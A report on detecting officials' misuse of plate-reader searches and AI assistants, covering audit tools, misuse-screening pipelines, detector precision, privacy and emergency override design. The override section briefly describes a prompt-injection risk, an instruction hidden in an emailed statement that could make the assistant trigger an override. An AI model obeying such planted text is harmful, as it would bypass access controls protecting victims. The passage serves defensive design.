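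Some misuse leaves almost nothing in the log for a reviewer to notice. *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect* (Putman, 2026) reports that a San Jose officer used his personal phone to find a vehicle on Flock and sent the location to his cousin, a domestic violence suspect. The cousin then tracked down his accuser. Because the officer messaged his cousin outside Flock's system, the accuser was better placed than any auditor to see that something was wrong. A department needs a way for people like her to complain to someone who is not a friend of the officer.

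The Post's investigation doesn't include a count of the cases that outsiders raised first. Most entries in the Institute for Justice's database don't include how the misuse was discovered. Among those that do, about a dozen mention an audit, and somewhat fewer mention a reporter, a victim or a complaint from the public. Most of the audit entries date from June 2026 or later, when the misuse of plate readers was already in the news, so departments may have found more misuse because they had started looking. The Post's reporting led to the discipline of two officers whose departments had neglected basic oversight, according to *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* (2026).

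The published totals differ mainly because they measure different things. The Institute for Justice began with stalking cases and has both a broader database and a separate article about those cases, *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Institute for Justice | At least 14 | Officers accused of stalking |
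| 4 August | The Washington Post | At least 50 | Officers accused of any unauthorised use, including 26 who allegedly spied on partners, exes or similar targets |
| 12 August | Institute for Justice | Over 100 | Incidents of all kinds, including wrongful stops |
| September | Institute for Justice | 197 | The same, with newer cases |

The Post was still using "at least 50" in early October, while the institute kept adding cases to its database. The institute's 197 includes drivers whom police stopped because a camera misread a plate, and agencies that shared data improperly. The totals therefore do not show a fourfold rise in officers caught between August and September.

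### Flock's Audit Assistance

Flock launched Audit Assistance in April 2026. The tool continuously monitors searches for patterns outside an agency's typical use, according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety introduces Audit Assistance tool for accountable public safety technology*. Flock told The Washington Post that the warning signs include repeated searches for one vehicle and searches by off-duty officers. Washington, DC's interim police chief said the tool flags a user who runs the same plate several times or for more than 30 days, according to FOX 5 DC's *DC Police investigate 2 potential cases of Flock camera misuse*. He stressed that the tool only flags activity for a person to review.

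Flock plans to go further and lock out any user whose activity meets "defined criteria" until an administrator has reviewed it. Langley announced this in August, along with the plan to make the tool compulsory by the end of 2026, but didn't publish the criteria. Keeping them secret makes it harder for officers to stay just below a threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the thresholds make sense.

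The tool has found misuse. Flock said that the police department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct. The sheriff of Bibb County, also in Georgia, credited it with exposing three deputies, according to Kantra. It also flagged one of two potential cases in Washington. These examples don't show how many cases it missed or how many honest officers it flagged.

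Flock has published no such figures. Langley's announcement gives an error rate of fewer than 9 per million, but that is for alerts about wanted vehicles, not for detecting misuse. He also cites an independent review by the security firm Bishop Fox, but presents it as part of the company's data security work. The ACLU objects that nobody independent has evaluated Audit Assistance, and that without knowing how many officers misuse Flock, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95 percent of them or 5 percent.

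False alarms matter more when the software locks people out. Flock has about 140,000 active users. Suppose one in 1,000 is misusing the system, and the tool locks out 90 percent of them and 1 percent of honest users. It would lock out 126 offenders and about 1,400 honest users, so about eleven of every twelve lockouts would be mistakes. The real rates may be much better or worse. Even so, a department needs someone on call to restore access quickly, or a detective could be locked out in the middle of a kidnapping case.

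Comparing each officer with the agency's typical use can also overlook misuse that is common there, such as looking up friends and relatives. An officer in Niceville, Florida, whose department fired him over 192 improper searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. Comparing each department with similar ones elsewhere would help settle such disputes.

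The alerts also have to reach someone trustworthy. Milwaukee prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock, alleging that the detective had misused it too. Alerts about reviewers and chiefs should therefore go to someone outside their chain of command.

To measure how quickly Audit Assistance catches familiar patterns, an independent evaluator could test it on old logs that contain known cases, such as the Milwaukee officer's 124 searches, and record how many searches he could have made before the tool flagged him. To estimate what it misses, reviewers would also have to examine a random sample of users it never flagged. If they checked 300 and found no misuse, the rate among unflagged users would probably be below 1 percent. Across Flock's whole customer base, that could still leave about 1,400 offenders, so a useful test would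 need a much larger sample.

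## Screening free-text prompts for misuse

Counting searches by target works poorly on free-text prompts because they have no field that identifies the person. A deputy who is following a woman he met could name her once and then write "her" or "the one from the restaurant", and a count of names would show only one request. If he pastes in her messages and asks what they reveal about her evenings, the assistant may answer without making a tool call that could be counted.

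The wording of a prompt often doesn't show whether the request is proper, as with the burglary detective's question about when a woman is home. AI companies can also struggle to tell from a chat whether someone asking about nuclear research is a scientist or wants to build a bomb, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

Judging one prompt at a time makes it more likely that harmless requests will be blocked and harmful ones missed. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests models on requests that look harmful until the user explains a harmless purpose later in the conversation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) covers hateful picture stories that users build from requests that each look innocent. A monitor that followed the whole session caught most of those stories and raised very few false alarms.

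### From the prompt log to a reviewer's list

An agency can recover some of the structure missing from free-text prompts with a review pipeline, a series of programs that reduces finished conversations to a short list for people to read. It can run overnight, so users don't have to wait for it. For example, it could review the session in which the investigator on Dale Whitcomb's fraud case looked up his own neighbour, Paul Renner.

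The pipeline starts by extracting people and places. A language model reads the conversation turn by turn, works out that "he" in the sixth turn means Renner, and writes a row for each request about each person. Each row contains the name, what the investigator wanted to know, and the words in the prompt that the model relied on. The model will sometimes match "he" to the wrong man, and a reviewer needs to see those words to catch the mistake.

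Ordinary software then joins the rows to case and staffing data. Renner isn't in the Whitcomb file. The personnel records list the investigator's address as number 14, and earlier police reports list Renner's as number 16 on the same street. Neither Renner's absence from the file nor the two addresses depend on how the investigator phrased his prompts. The software can also compare the rows with protective orders and shift rosters, much as it would for plate searches.

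Next, a language model scores the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares inputs for this step, including a single message, a list of the user's requests, and the full conversation with the assistant's replies. The model writes two or three sentences of reasoning, then gives a score from 1 (harmless) to 10 (the assistant is clearly carrying out a malicious command).

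A police force would need a different question, because looking up an address isn't malicious in itself. The force could ask whether the conversation contains a work reason for each person singled out, and require the model to quote that reason or answer that there is none. The model also needs the joined facts, such as that Renner lives next door. A high score can move a conversation up the list, but any conversation in which an officer asked about someone who has a protective order against him should stay on the list whatever its score.

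The pipeline then uses an embedding model to group conversations with similar meanings and a language model to describe each group. If school police used an assistant to check whether pupils lived in the district, as school police in Buford did with plate readers, a reviewer might let any single request pass, but a group of 300 would reveal a practice that the agency may never have approved. Grouping also saves time, because a reviewer can clear a hundred flags from the same training exercise together.

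Finally, a human reviewer receives a ranked list. In the entry for the Whitcomb session, the reviewer might read that the user looked up a neighbour who isn't in the case, called him "a possible victim" without any supporting record, and asked when he was out. Possible danger to someone should count for more in the ranking than the model's confidence. The reviewer marks each entry as proper, improper or unclear, and the agency can calculate the screen's precision from those marks.

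### Ten thousand flags for ninety-five improper prompts

Precision is the share of flagged requests that turn out to be improper. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that were improper before any screening. Suppose staff send 1,000,000 prompts and 100 of them are improper. A screen catches 95 percent of the improper prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the proper ones:

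- Improper prompts flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Proper prompts flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Precision: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.9 percent

At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 841 hours to check the flags from a million prompts. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil receives that many prompts in roughly three days, so the department would need about 37 people reviewing flags eight hours a day, seven days a week. More than 99 percent of the flagged prompts would be innocent.

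Catching the last five improper prompts would still leave precision at only 1 percent. Reducing false flags to one in every 1,000 proper prompts would raise it to nearly 9 percent.

A second, slower model can reduce false flags by rereading each flagged prompt along with the rest of the conversation and the joined records. If it keeps 90 percent of the real cases and clears 95 percent of the false ones, reviewers have 586 flags to read instead of 10,094, but the two stages together catch only about 86 of the 100 improper prompts.

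Another way is to score users. Suppose the million prompts come from 10,000 people who send 100 each, and five of them sent 20 improper prompts each. An honest user gets one false flag on average and has about a 0.34 percent chance of getting five or more. Each offender gets about 20 flags. If reviewers look only at people with at least five flags, they see about 34 honest users and all five offenders.

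| Method | What reviewers read | Improper among them | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 10,094 prompts | 95 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Screen and second stage | 586 prompts | 86 | 15% | 49 hours |
| Users with five or more flags | 39 users | 5 | 13% | 20 hours, at half an hour per user |

Both improvements rest on generous assumptions. Two models that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. If the second stage cleared only half of the false flags, precision would be 1.7 percent. The second stage should therefore use evidence the first stage didn't have, such as the case file.

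False flags will not fall evenly on honest users. A detective in a domestic-violence unit asks about former partners and their whereabouts all day, so she would top the list of flagged users every week. Comparing her with colleagues in the same unit helps, provided they use the assistant properly. Scoring by user also fails if 100 people send one improper prompt each, because each would get about two flags, as would about a quarter of honest users. An agency therefore still needs to send reviewers any single conversation with strong evidence of misuse, whatever the user's total.

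### What tests of language-model screens found

No one seems to have published tests of misuse screening on officials' own prompts. The nearest evidence comes from insider-threat detection, where software searches records of logins, emails and file transfers for employees who steal data or do damage.

In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) gave two models 385 artificial log messages, four of which showed insider threats. In three runs, both models caught all four. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the innocent messages, and GPT-4o about 44 percent. Four cases are too few to establish a detection rate, since a model that caught only half of such messages would have a 6 percent chance of catching all four. Sonnet had generated the messages, which may have given it an advantage.

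*DMFI* (2025) describes a language-model detector tuned for this task. On two benchmark datasets, it caught 93 to 94 percent of the threats and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of innocent activity, close to the rates in the worked example. At those rates, its precision of about 95 percent is possible only if roughly one item in six was malicious.

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a two-stage design that resembles the prompt pipeline more closely. One model reads a user's timeline ten events at a time and scores 17 warning signs, such as after-hours activity and use of USB drives. A second model reads the sequence of scores and decides which stretches are malicious. In its best setup, the system caught 94.5 percent of the malicious stretches with a precision of 48.6 percent.

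Because 46 percent of the test items were malicious, flagging everything would have done nearly as well, so this result is less of an improvement on 0.9 percent than it appears. The published rates imply that the system flagged about 86 percent of the innocent items. These were hard to classify because they came from the offenders' own timelines just before and after the attacks. Alghamdi and colleagues warn that precision would be lower on ordinary activity.

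The last column below applies each detector's rates to a log in which one item in 10,000 is improper.

| Detector | Improper items caught | Innocent items flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, Gelman and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, Gelman and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 44% | 2% | 0.02% |
| *DMFI* | 93–94% | 1% | 95% | About 1% |
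| Alghamdi and colleagues | 94% | 86% | 49% | 0.01% |

Alghamdi and colleagues also tested whether a user's history helps. With one pair of models, adding the user's similar past activity cut false flags from 4,490 to 3,447, but detection also fell from about 90 percent to 73 percent, so the system was flagging less overall. On a second dataset of network traffic, grouping the log by user instead of by connection raised precision from 20 to 36 percent. This only weakly supports scoring by user, because about 36 percent of the items in the grouped version were malicious anyway.

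The AI company Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, for chats about nuclear weapons. Anthropic has tested it on real conversations. On hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 percent, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 100 of these, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as 3 percent, or 30,000 in a million harmless prompts.

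The classifier produced false flags once Anthropic ran it on part of the traffic to Claude, its assistant. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that the company has used the same technique, called hierarchical summarization, to watch for misuse when Claude operates a computer. They call it early research.

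*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to get round a model's safety training. A threshold that worked well on artificial harmless chats wrongly flagged more than 90 percent of real harmless ones. A police force should therefore set its threshold using its own staff's conversations, after people have checked a sample, rather than a vendor's test set.

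### Clio and the summaries that followed

Clio is a well-documented example of the grouping step. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built it at Anthropic to study how people use Claude without reading their chats. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups the summaries by meaning and drops groups with too few users. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another removes descriptions that still contain private information.

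In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio sorted 94 percent into the right broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an agency could probably afford to try it.

Clio protects users' privacy much less when the company uses it to look for misuse. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the company then switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may see the results. Some such change is unavoidable, because stopping misuse requires identifying who is responsible. An agency that screens for misuse with similar software therefore shouldn't tell its staff that the review is anonymous.

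By grouping similar conversations, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules. This method is poorly suited to finding one officer who asks about his ex-wife, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably determine intent or find rare behaviour. They don't punish anyone solely because their conversations fall into a suspicious group.

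Later systems for summarising use have mostly tried to strengthen the privacy protection or open the results to outsiders. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, at Google, added differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result. In its simplest form, for every possible result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

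The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies the method to requests for Google's Nano Banana image tool. A police force could use it to publish what its staff ask an assistant to do, but not to find a stalker among them, because the method is designed to hide whether any one conversation was in the data.

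Anthropic (2026) has since renamed Clio to Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the grouped results. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that such layered protections are enough.

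Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives researchers advice that is also useful to anyone who reviews staff prompts. It warns that descriptions of grouped conversations can "assume the worst". For example, ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". A model required to name a problem in every conversation will report one in every conversation, so the question should allow "nothing notable" as an answer. The appendix also advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is.

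These errors are hard to notice in research because nobody is allowed to read the conversations. A misuse reviewer can read them, and should before accusing anyone, because a summary that an officer "gathered information on a woman's movements" could describe stalking or a missing-person inquiry.

### Estimating what the screen misses

Reviewers' marks give the precision of a screen but not its detection rate, because nobody has reviewed the prompts it didn't flag. An agency can estimate the detection rate by planting test conversations in the log. Someone who knows past misuse cases writes them, using test accounts and invented people so that nobody's real file is opened. The tests should include misuse that looks routine, such as an officer who gives "possible witness" as his reason and asks for one address.

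If the screen flags 95 of 100 planted conversations, its true detection rate for misuse like the planted examples is probably between 89 and 98 percent. The reviewers shouldn't know which conversations are planted, because a planted conversation that a reviewer clears also counts as a miss. Anthropic got a test of this kind by chance when staff who didn't know about the nuclear classifier tried dangerous prompts on Claude during routine work and the classifier flagged the prompts.

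Planted conversations can test only the kinds of misuse their writer thought of. Random checks of unflagged prompts can find other kinds, but they are very inefficient. In the worked example, the screen misses five improper prompts among 989,906 unflagged ones. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, reviewers would have to read about 446,000 prompts, which would take 37,000 hours. If they read 3,000 and found no improper ones, up to about 990 could remain, and the screen might be catching fewer than one in ten improper prompts.

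Reviewers' time is better spent on prompts that scored just below the flagging threshold than on those that scored low. Suppose 20,000 prompts fall just below it, and reviewers read 1,000 of them at random and find two improper ones. The estimate for all 20,000 is then about 40, but with only two cases found, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 145. Reviewers still need to read a smaller sample of low-scoring prompts, in case the model consistently misses some kind of misuse.

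Grouping conversations can show reviewers where to look. Tamkin and colleagues had a model separately score conversations for concern, then compared the scores with how often the company's existing safety classifiers flagged each group. The classifiers flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged many people who wanted help with a CV, possibly because CVs are full of personal details. A government screen that looks for personal details would probably also wrongly flag routine human resources work.

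Complaints from the public provide another check on the screen, because they don't depend on the software. If victims' complaints expose ten officers and the screen flagged only four of them, the agency has good reason to doubt a detection rate of 95 percent.

### Privacy, candour and dissent

To find the few improper prompts, the pipeline has to process all of them, including harmless ones such as a request for help with a letter about cancer leave. An agency can't avoid this intrusion entirely, but it can limit it by running the models on its own systems and promptly deleting the rows extracted from conversations that nobody flagged.

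No one seems to have published measurements of how monitoring changes what officials type into a chatbot. Some will probably switch to a chatbot on their own phones, as they might if every prompt needed a case number. Others may stop asking questions that the agency should want them to ask. An officer who types "Am I allowed to look up my sister's boyfriend?" is checking the rules before acting, but a screen could easily flag the prompt. Reviewers should treat such a question as a request for advice unless a search followed it.

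An agency that warns its staff about monitoring, as the GSA does on USAi, could reduce needless fear by also explaining what the screen looks for. A broad description, such as "lookups of people with no link to a case", is enough, and the agency can keep the exact thresholds secret.

A larger danger is that reviewers start looking for disloyal staff. The US Defense Department already has an office for insider risk, the Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center. The department created it after a shooting by a contractor at the Washington Navy Yard and the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. CDO Magazine's *DCSA Taps AI and Expert Judgment Tools to Spot Insider Threats* (2025) reports that the center's director, James Shappell, said AI should speed up early detection but the agency must "not lose the human in the loop".

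Human review can catch some of a model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect employees from a reviewer who wants to find critics. An employee who plans to report illegal surveillance might ask the assistant which office takes complaints and whether she may attach a classified document. Someone planning a leak could ask much the same questions. A screen designed to flag employees who pose a risk will list both of them, and may also list anyone who drafts an angry letter about a new policy.

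Screening should focus on the request, such as whether it singles out a person without a work reason. An agency that also wants to look for leaks should run a separate screen with its own rules and reviewers. Reviewers shouldn't be able to search prompts for words such as "union" or "inspector general". Group summaries also need care, because describing complaints about a supervisor in a team of 12 comes close to naming the people who complained. Tamkin and colleagues treat information that identifies a 15-person business as private for a similar reason.

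Someone outside the reviewers' chain of command, such as an inspector general, should approve any change to what the screen looks for. That person can also test the reviewers by planting a harmless draft complaint about the agency's head and checking the log to see whether anyone opens it.

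## Letting staff override the controls in an emergency

Controls that run before a search will sometimes block an urgent one. For example, a child may be missing when the useful file belongs to another unit and the lawyer who approves searches has gone home. A break-the-glass override lets staff bypass the control in such cases and postpones the check until afterwards. Most of the evidence on how it works in practice comes from hospitals.

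### How a doctor breaks the glass

Suppose an unconscious woman arrives in an emergency department, and the doctor on duty isn't listed as treating her. When he tries to open her chart, he sees a warning that access is restricted and that someone will review it. After he logs in again and states why he needs the chart, it opens for a limited time, such as the rest of his shift. The system alerts the privacy office, which later checks whether he was treating her.

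The second login matters on a ward where several people share a computer. *Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance for the health sector, says the log should show the actual person who had access, which it can't do if a doctor walks away from an open screen and someone else uses it. Hospitals also use the procedure for outsiders. The American Medical Association describes emergency staff from another hospital having to record a clinical reason before they open a restricted chart. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* proposes that patients carry a card with a code on it. If a patient is unconscious and can't consent, a clinician could scan the code to reach a "Break Glass" option.

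*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, points out that health care allows access when in doubt, while most safety-critical systems, such as railway signals and nuclear plants, refuse it. According to *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), care is too unpredictable for strict rules, and in a crisis getting the information matters more than privacy. A wrongful refusal can kill the patient, but the hospital can punish wrongful access later.

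A simple formula captures the trade-off. Let p be the chance that a request is genuine, D the harm from refusing a genuine one, and A the harm from allowing an improper one. Allowing the request does less harm on average if:

p × D > (1 − p) × A

If a wrongful refusal is 100 times as bad as a wrongful access, the system should allow any request with more than about a 1 percent chance of being genuine.

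Police forces can't simply copy the hospital rule, because wrongful access to their records can also get someone killed. An officer who learns where his ex-wife has moved could go to her home that night, and disciplining him next month won't protect her. If wrongly granting access is as harmful as wrongly refusing it, the request has to be more likely genuine than not. The hospital rule seems reasonable for old burglary reports, but no officer should be able to open protected addresses or informants' names just by saying there is an emergency.

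### An exception used 295,000 times in a month

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital record system in Central Norway where staff could grant themselves access to a patient's record. In one month they did so more than 295,000 times. They opened about 54 percent of 99,352 patients' records this way, and 43 percent of the 12,258 users did it at least once. Those users averaged about 56 overrides each.

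Checking a month's overrides at two minutes each would take nearly 10,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time. The reasons in the log were little help, because most were ready-made or uninformative. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible.

Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007) heard the study presented and noted in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference* that about 25 percent of all accesses were exceptions. This is compatible with the 54 percent, which is the share of patients whose records staff opened by override at least once, however often they also opened them in the normal way.

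These figures are a poor measure of snooping, because most of the overrides were probably ordinary treatment that the permissions had failed to anticipate, such as a specialist called to another ward. Haigh and colleagues noted that the exceptions were concentrated in certain wards, which fits this explanation, since curiosity about neighbours and colleagues should be spread more evenly. But any snooping would have been hard to spot among so many overrides, and staff who click through the same warning 56 times a month stop reading it.

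One way to reduce overrides is to base normal permissions on the work staff are doing. Since 2001, Norway has required hospitals to base access on decisions about care, so that a decision to treat a patient opens her record to the staff involved. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a student thesis, simulated the change to this system from access based only on roles. It found that auditing even a few percent of the overrides at a large hospital would be a very big job under the old system, and that the new one would probably help.

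Hystad surveyed people who used or ran the new system and took reports from a hospital trust's database. Staff still relied heavily on exceptions, and nobody systematically followed up the long logs. He had no before-and-after comparison, so the new system may have reduced the number of overrides without solving the problem. Some people he surveyed wanted overrides to be easier to use. That is understandable on a busy ward, but it would probably make the logs longer.

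The Norwegian figures shouldn't be read as a typical rate today, because they are twenty years old and comparable counts from current hospitals are hard to find. Newer evidence from medicine cabinets is similar. These cabinets hold back a drug until a pharmacist has checked the order, but nurses can override them. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, reports frequent overrides that weren't urgent. Possible causes include queues at the cabinet and confusion about when an override is allowed. One suggested fix is for doctors to write prescriptions on time, so that nurses don't need to override the cabinet.

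Before a police force switches on a new control, it can check whether staff would need to override it too often. For a month, the software could record each request the control would have blocked but let it through. If 43 percent of staff would have needed an override, the permissions are wrong and the force should correct them first. Hystad's hospital system separates "green-light" access from "blue-light" access, which is for emergencies. This separation is worth copying because it keeps routine exceptions out of the emergency log, so a reviewer can treat each entry there as unusual.

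### The emergency exception at the FBI

A 2024 law requires FBI staff to get approval before searching Section 702 data for an American, but they can skip approval if they reasonably believe the search could help to reduce or remove a threat to life or of serious bodily harm. The law's other requirements still apply, including the duty to write down the facts behind the search.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that in three searches in the law's first year, users recorded the threat and skipped approval, as the law allows, but didn't write down enough facts to show that the search was likely to find foreign intelligence. All three searches met the legal standard, and only the paperwork was at fault. This is an easy mistake under pressure, because a user who has just explained that someone may die may well think he has already justified the search. The form should have separate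 fields for the danger and for how the search would help.

Emergency batch searches were rare. Between March 2022 and May 2025, FBI staff ran three without prior approval, two in autumn 2022 and one in summer 2024, while lawyers approved 243 others. This suggests that emergency overrides need not become routine, at least where Justice Department lawyers review every batch. But staff were running few batches of any kind by 2024, and the count doesn't show whether the three emergencies were real.

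Even in an emergency, FBI staff need someone else's approval for the most sensitive searches. They may not search Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime, except in a few situations that include a threat to life. In those situations, FBI policy still requires a lawyer's approval, and technical staff run the search and pass on the results. The FBI also needs a member of Congress's consent to search for that member solely to prepare a warning briefing for them, unless the deputy director decides the circumstances are urgent enough to proceed without it.

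The law gave the Justice Department 180 days to audit each search for an American, but its lawyers started reviewing each week's searches the following week. Six months would be far too long to wait to audit an emergency override. By then, the people involved will have forgotten the details and the person searched for may be in danger.

### Flock's emergency bypass

Agencies will also be able to bypass Flock's upcoming case-code requirement in emergencies, and the software will flag every such search for an administrator to review, according to Langley. His announcement doesn't define an emergency or set a deadline for the review. The trade magazine Security Management notes that many of Flock's changes will work only if customers enforce them, and this one depends on the administrator reviewing the flagged searches.

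Officers who can't remember their case number will be tempted to use the bypass. It may also flag officers who are doing nothing wrong. Rankin and Lauer report that the code must come from the department's records management system, but an officer answering a new call may have only a dispatch number. If Flock doesn't accept the dispatch number, he will have to declare an emergency for a routine search, and the emergency flags will soon look like the Norwegian log.

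Langley claims that Flock helped to find more than 1,000 missing people in July 2026. Flock has about 7,000 customer agencies, so that is about one person for every seven agencies. This is only a crude guide to how often agencies need an emergency bypass, because officers also search for missing people they don't find and face other emergencies. Still, a small department that bypasses the controls dozens of times a month should have to explain why.

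### Harm that a later review can't undo

Reviewing access afterwards works best when the access itself does limited harm. A nurse who reads a colleague's chart has violated the colleague's privacy, but she saw only what was in the chart, and the hospital can discipline her before she does it again.

A single override can do more damage when the system is an assistant. An officer might ask for everything the department holds on a woman and receive a page with her new address, her car, her sister's phone number and the evenings she is usually out. He could photograph the screen or copy the text into a message. A reviewer could close his account and delete the page the next morning, but the officer would still have his copy.

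Some actions taken during an override can't be undone. If an assistant deletes a witness statement, the agency may be able to restore it from a backup. If it emails a witness's name to the wrong person, the agency can't undo the disclosure once somebody has read the email. The prospect of punishment still deters misuse, but it may not deter a person who plans to use the information immediately.

An emergency is a good reason to let staff read more, but a much weaker reason to let them copy, send or delete more. Almost no emergency requires staff to delete a record. Some require them to send a message quickly, such as a missing child's description, but a second person can check the text in less than a minute.

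### An override for an assistant

No one seems to have published a tested break-the-glass design for an AI assistant, so an agency would have to adapt the version hospitals use. A single switch that turns off every control would be easy to build but much too broad. In most emergencies only one or two controls are in the way, so the user should have to choose which to lift.

| Control | What the override changes | Time limit | What stays in force |
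|---|---|---|---|
| Case requirement | The assistant runs searches without a case or dispatch number, for example while the records system is down | 24 hours to add a number or record the outcome | Login, written reason and full prompt log |
| Retrieval scope | The assistant can read files outside the case about people the user names | 2 hours | The bar on informant files and protected addresses |
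| Prior approval | The search runs at once, and a supervisor gets an alert | 2 hours, or until the supervisor ends it | A written fact linking each new person to the emergency |

The time limits are only starting points, and an agency should adjust them once it knows how long its emergencies last.

The override should apply only to a short list of tools, such as searching police reports and looking up a named person's car. It should not let staff export files, edit records or search long lists of names. An officer who needs a protected address can phone a duty inspector, who opens that one file under her own login. This is slower, but it prevents any one person from finding out where a woman is hiding by claiming an emergency.

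The user should start the override with a button outside the chat, and the language model should have no way to press it. Otherwise an instruction hidden in a suspect's emailed statement could trigger the override. Ordinary software should check the second login and then widen the permissions on each tool.

The override should also have its own session, so that the retrieved files don't stay in the context of an ordinary chat. When the override ends, the software should close the session and keep the text for the reviewer. If the staff member needs the material the next day, he can ask for it through the normal route.

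The emergency may last longer than the two-hour override. The supervisor can extend the override, and if nobody answers, the officer should be able to renew it once by giving a new reason while the software alerts someone more senior. Locking him out during a search for a child would be worse than one more entry to review.

### A missing child, from override to review

Suppose nine-year-old Ella Novak hasn't come home from school. Her mother tells the dispatcher that a former partner, Sean Pruitt, has threatened to take Ella. The responding officer has a dispatch number, which the assistant accepts in place of a case number, so he doesn't need to override the case number requirement. But he can't open the family unit's file on Pruitt, and he normally needs a supervisor's approval to search the plate readers.

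| Time | What happens | What the reviewer finds next morning |
|---|---|---|
| 16:40 | The mother calls, and the dispatcher creates an incident | A recording confirms the call |
| 16:52 | The officer lifts retrieval scope and prior approval, and types that Pruitt threatened to take Ella | The reason matches the recording |
| 16:54 | The assistant finds the address of Pruitt's sister in the family unit's file | Proper, since the reason names Pruitt |
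| 17:03 | The officer searches for Pruitt's car since the end of school | Proper, and no wider than necessary |
| 17:10 | He asks the assistant to send Pruitt's history to every patrol car. The duty inspector cuts it to a description and a plate, then confirms | Proper after the cut |
| 17:41 | A patrol finds Ella at the sister's house and reports it by radio | The radio log confirms the time |
| 17:44 | The officer asks for past reports on the mother's new boyfriend | Unclear, because Ella was already safe |
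| 17:48 | The duty inspector ends the override | The session closed at once |

Someone from outside the officer's team should do the review, starting with records the officer didn't write. The dispatcher's recording and the radio log show that the emergency was real and when it ended.

The search at 17:44 needs an explanation. The officer may have missed the radio message, or he may have been worried about sending Ella back to a home with the boyfriend in it. Or he may know the boyfriend and have taken the chance to look him up. The reviewer asks him that day, while he still remembers, and checks his answer with the family unit. An officer can use a real emergency to hide a search made for private reasons, and a reviewer who only confirms that the child was missing will overlook it.

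Finally, the reviewer deals with what the assistant produced. The passages that led to Ella go into the case file under its restrictions. The history of Pruitt that the inspector cut, and any unneeded details about the boyfriend, stay in the restricted log. If the officer had copied any of it elsewhere, the reviewer would have to find out who received it.

### Signs that an override is failing

A simple first measure is the number of overrides per user each month, calculated separately for each unit. A high rate across a whole unit usually means its permissions don't fit its work. The reasons staff typed for their overrides should show what to fix. Rostad and Edsberg found the few informative reasons in the Norwegian log useful for this.

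The agency should also track the share of overrides that someone reviewed by the deadline, such as the end of the next working day. The total has to include overrides that nobody has reviewed, or a department could report that every review was on time by leaving out the difficult ones. The share can also be high because reviewers approve overrides without reading them. If they approve 200 in a row without asking anyone a question, an outside inspector should check some of them.

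A third check is to count how many overrides the software can later match to a case or a call. Some legitimate overrides will have no case, for example if a missing man is found asleep upstairs, but the dispatcher's record should still show the call. Reviewers should look first at overrides with neither. A match shouldn't count if the officer created the incident record himself after starting the override.

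Repeated use by the same people is harder to interpret, because chance alone produces some of it. Suppose 200 officers average one override each per quarter, and emergencies fall on them at random. In a given quarter, the chance that at least one officer will have five or more overrides is roughly 50 percent. The chance that anyone will have eight or more is about 0.2 percent, so eight deserves a close look. Emergencies don't really fall at random, so the agency should compare people who do similar work.

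Very few overrides can also be a bad sign. If a force never uses its override, officers may be borrowing logins from colleagues with wider access, or giving up on searches that could have helped. The agency can compare the log with its emergency calls and ask officers how they got the information they needed. It can also stage a drill with an invented child and time how long an officer takes to reach the right file, because staff will find another way in if the override takes ten minutes.

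## Acting on what a review finds

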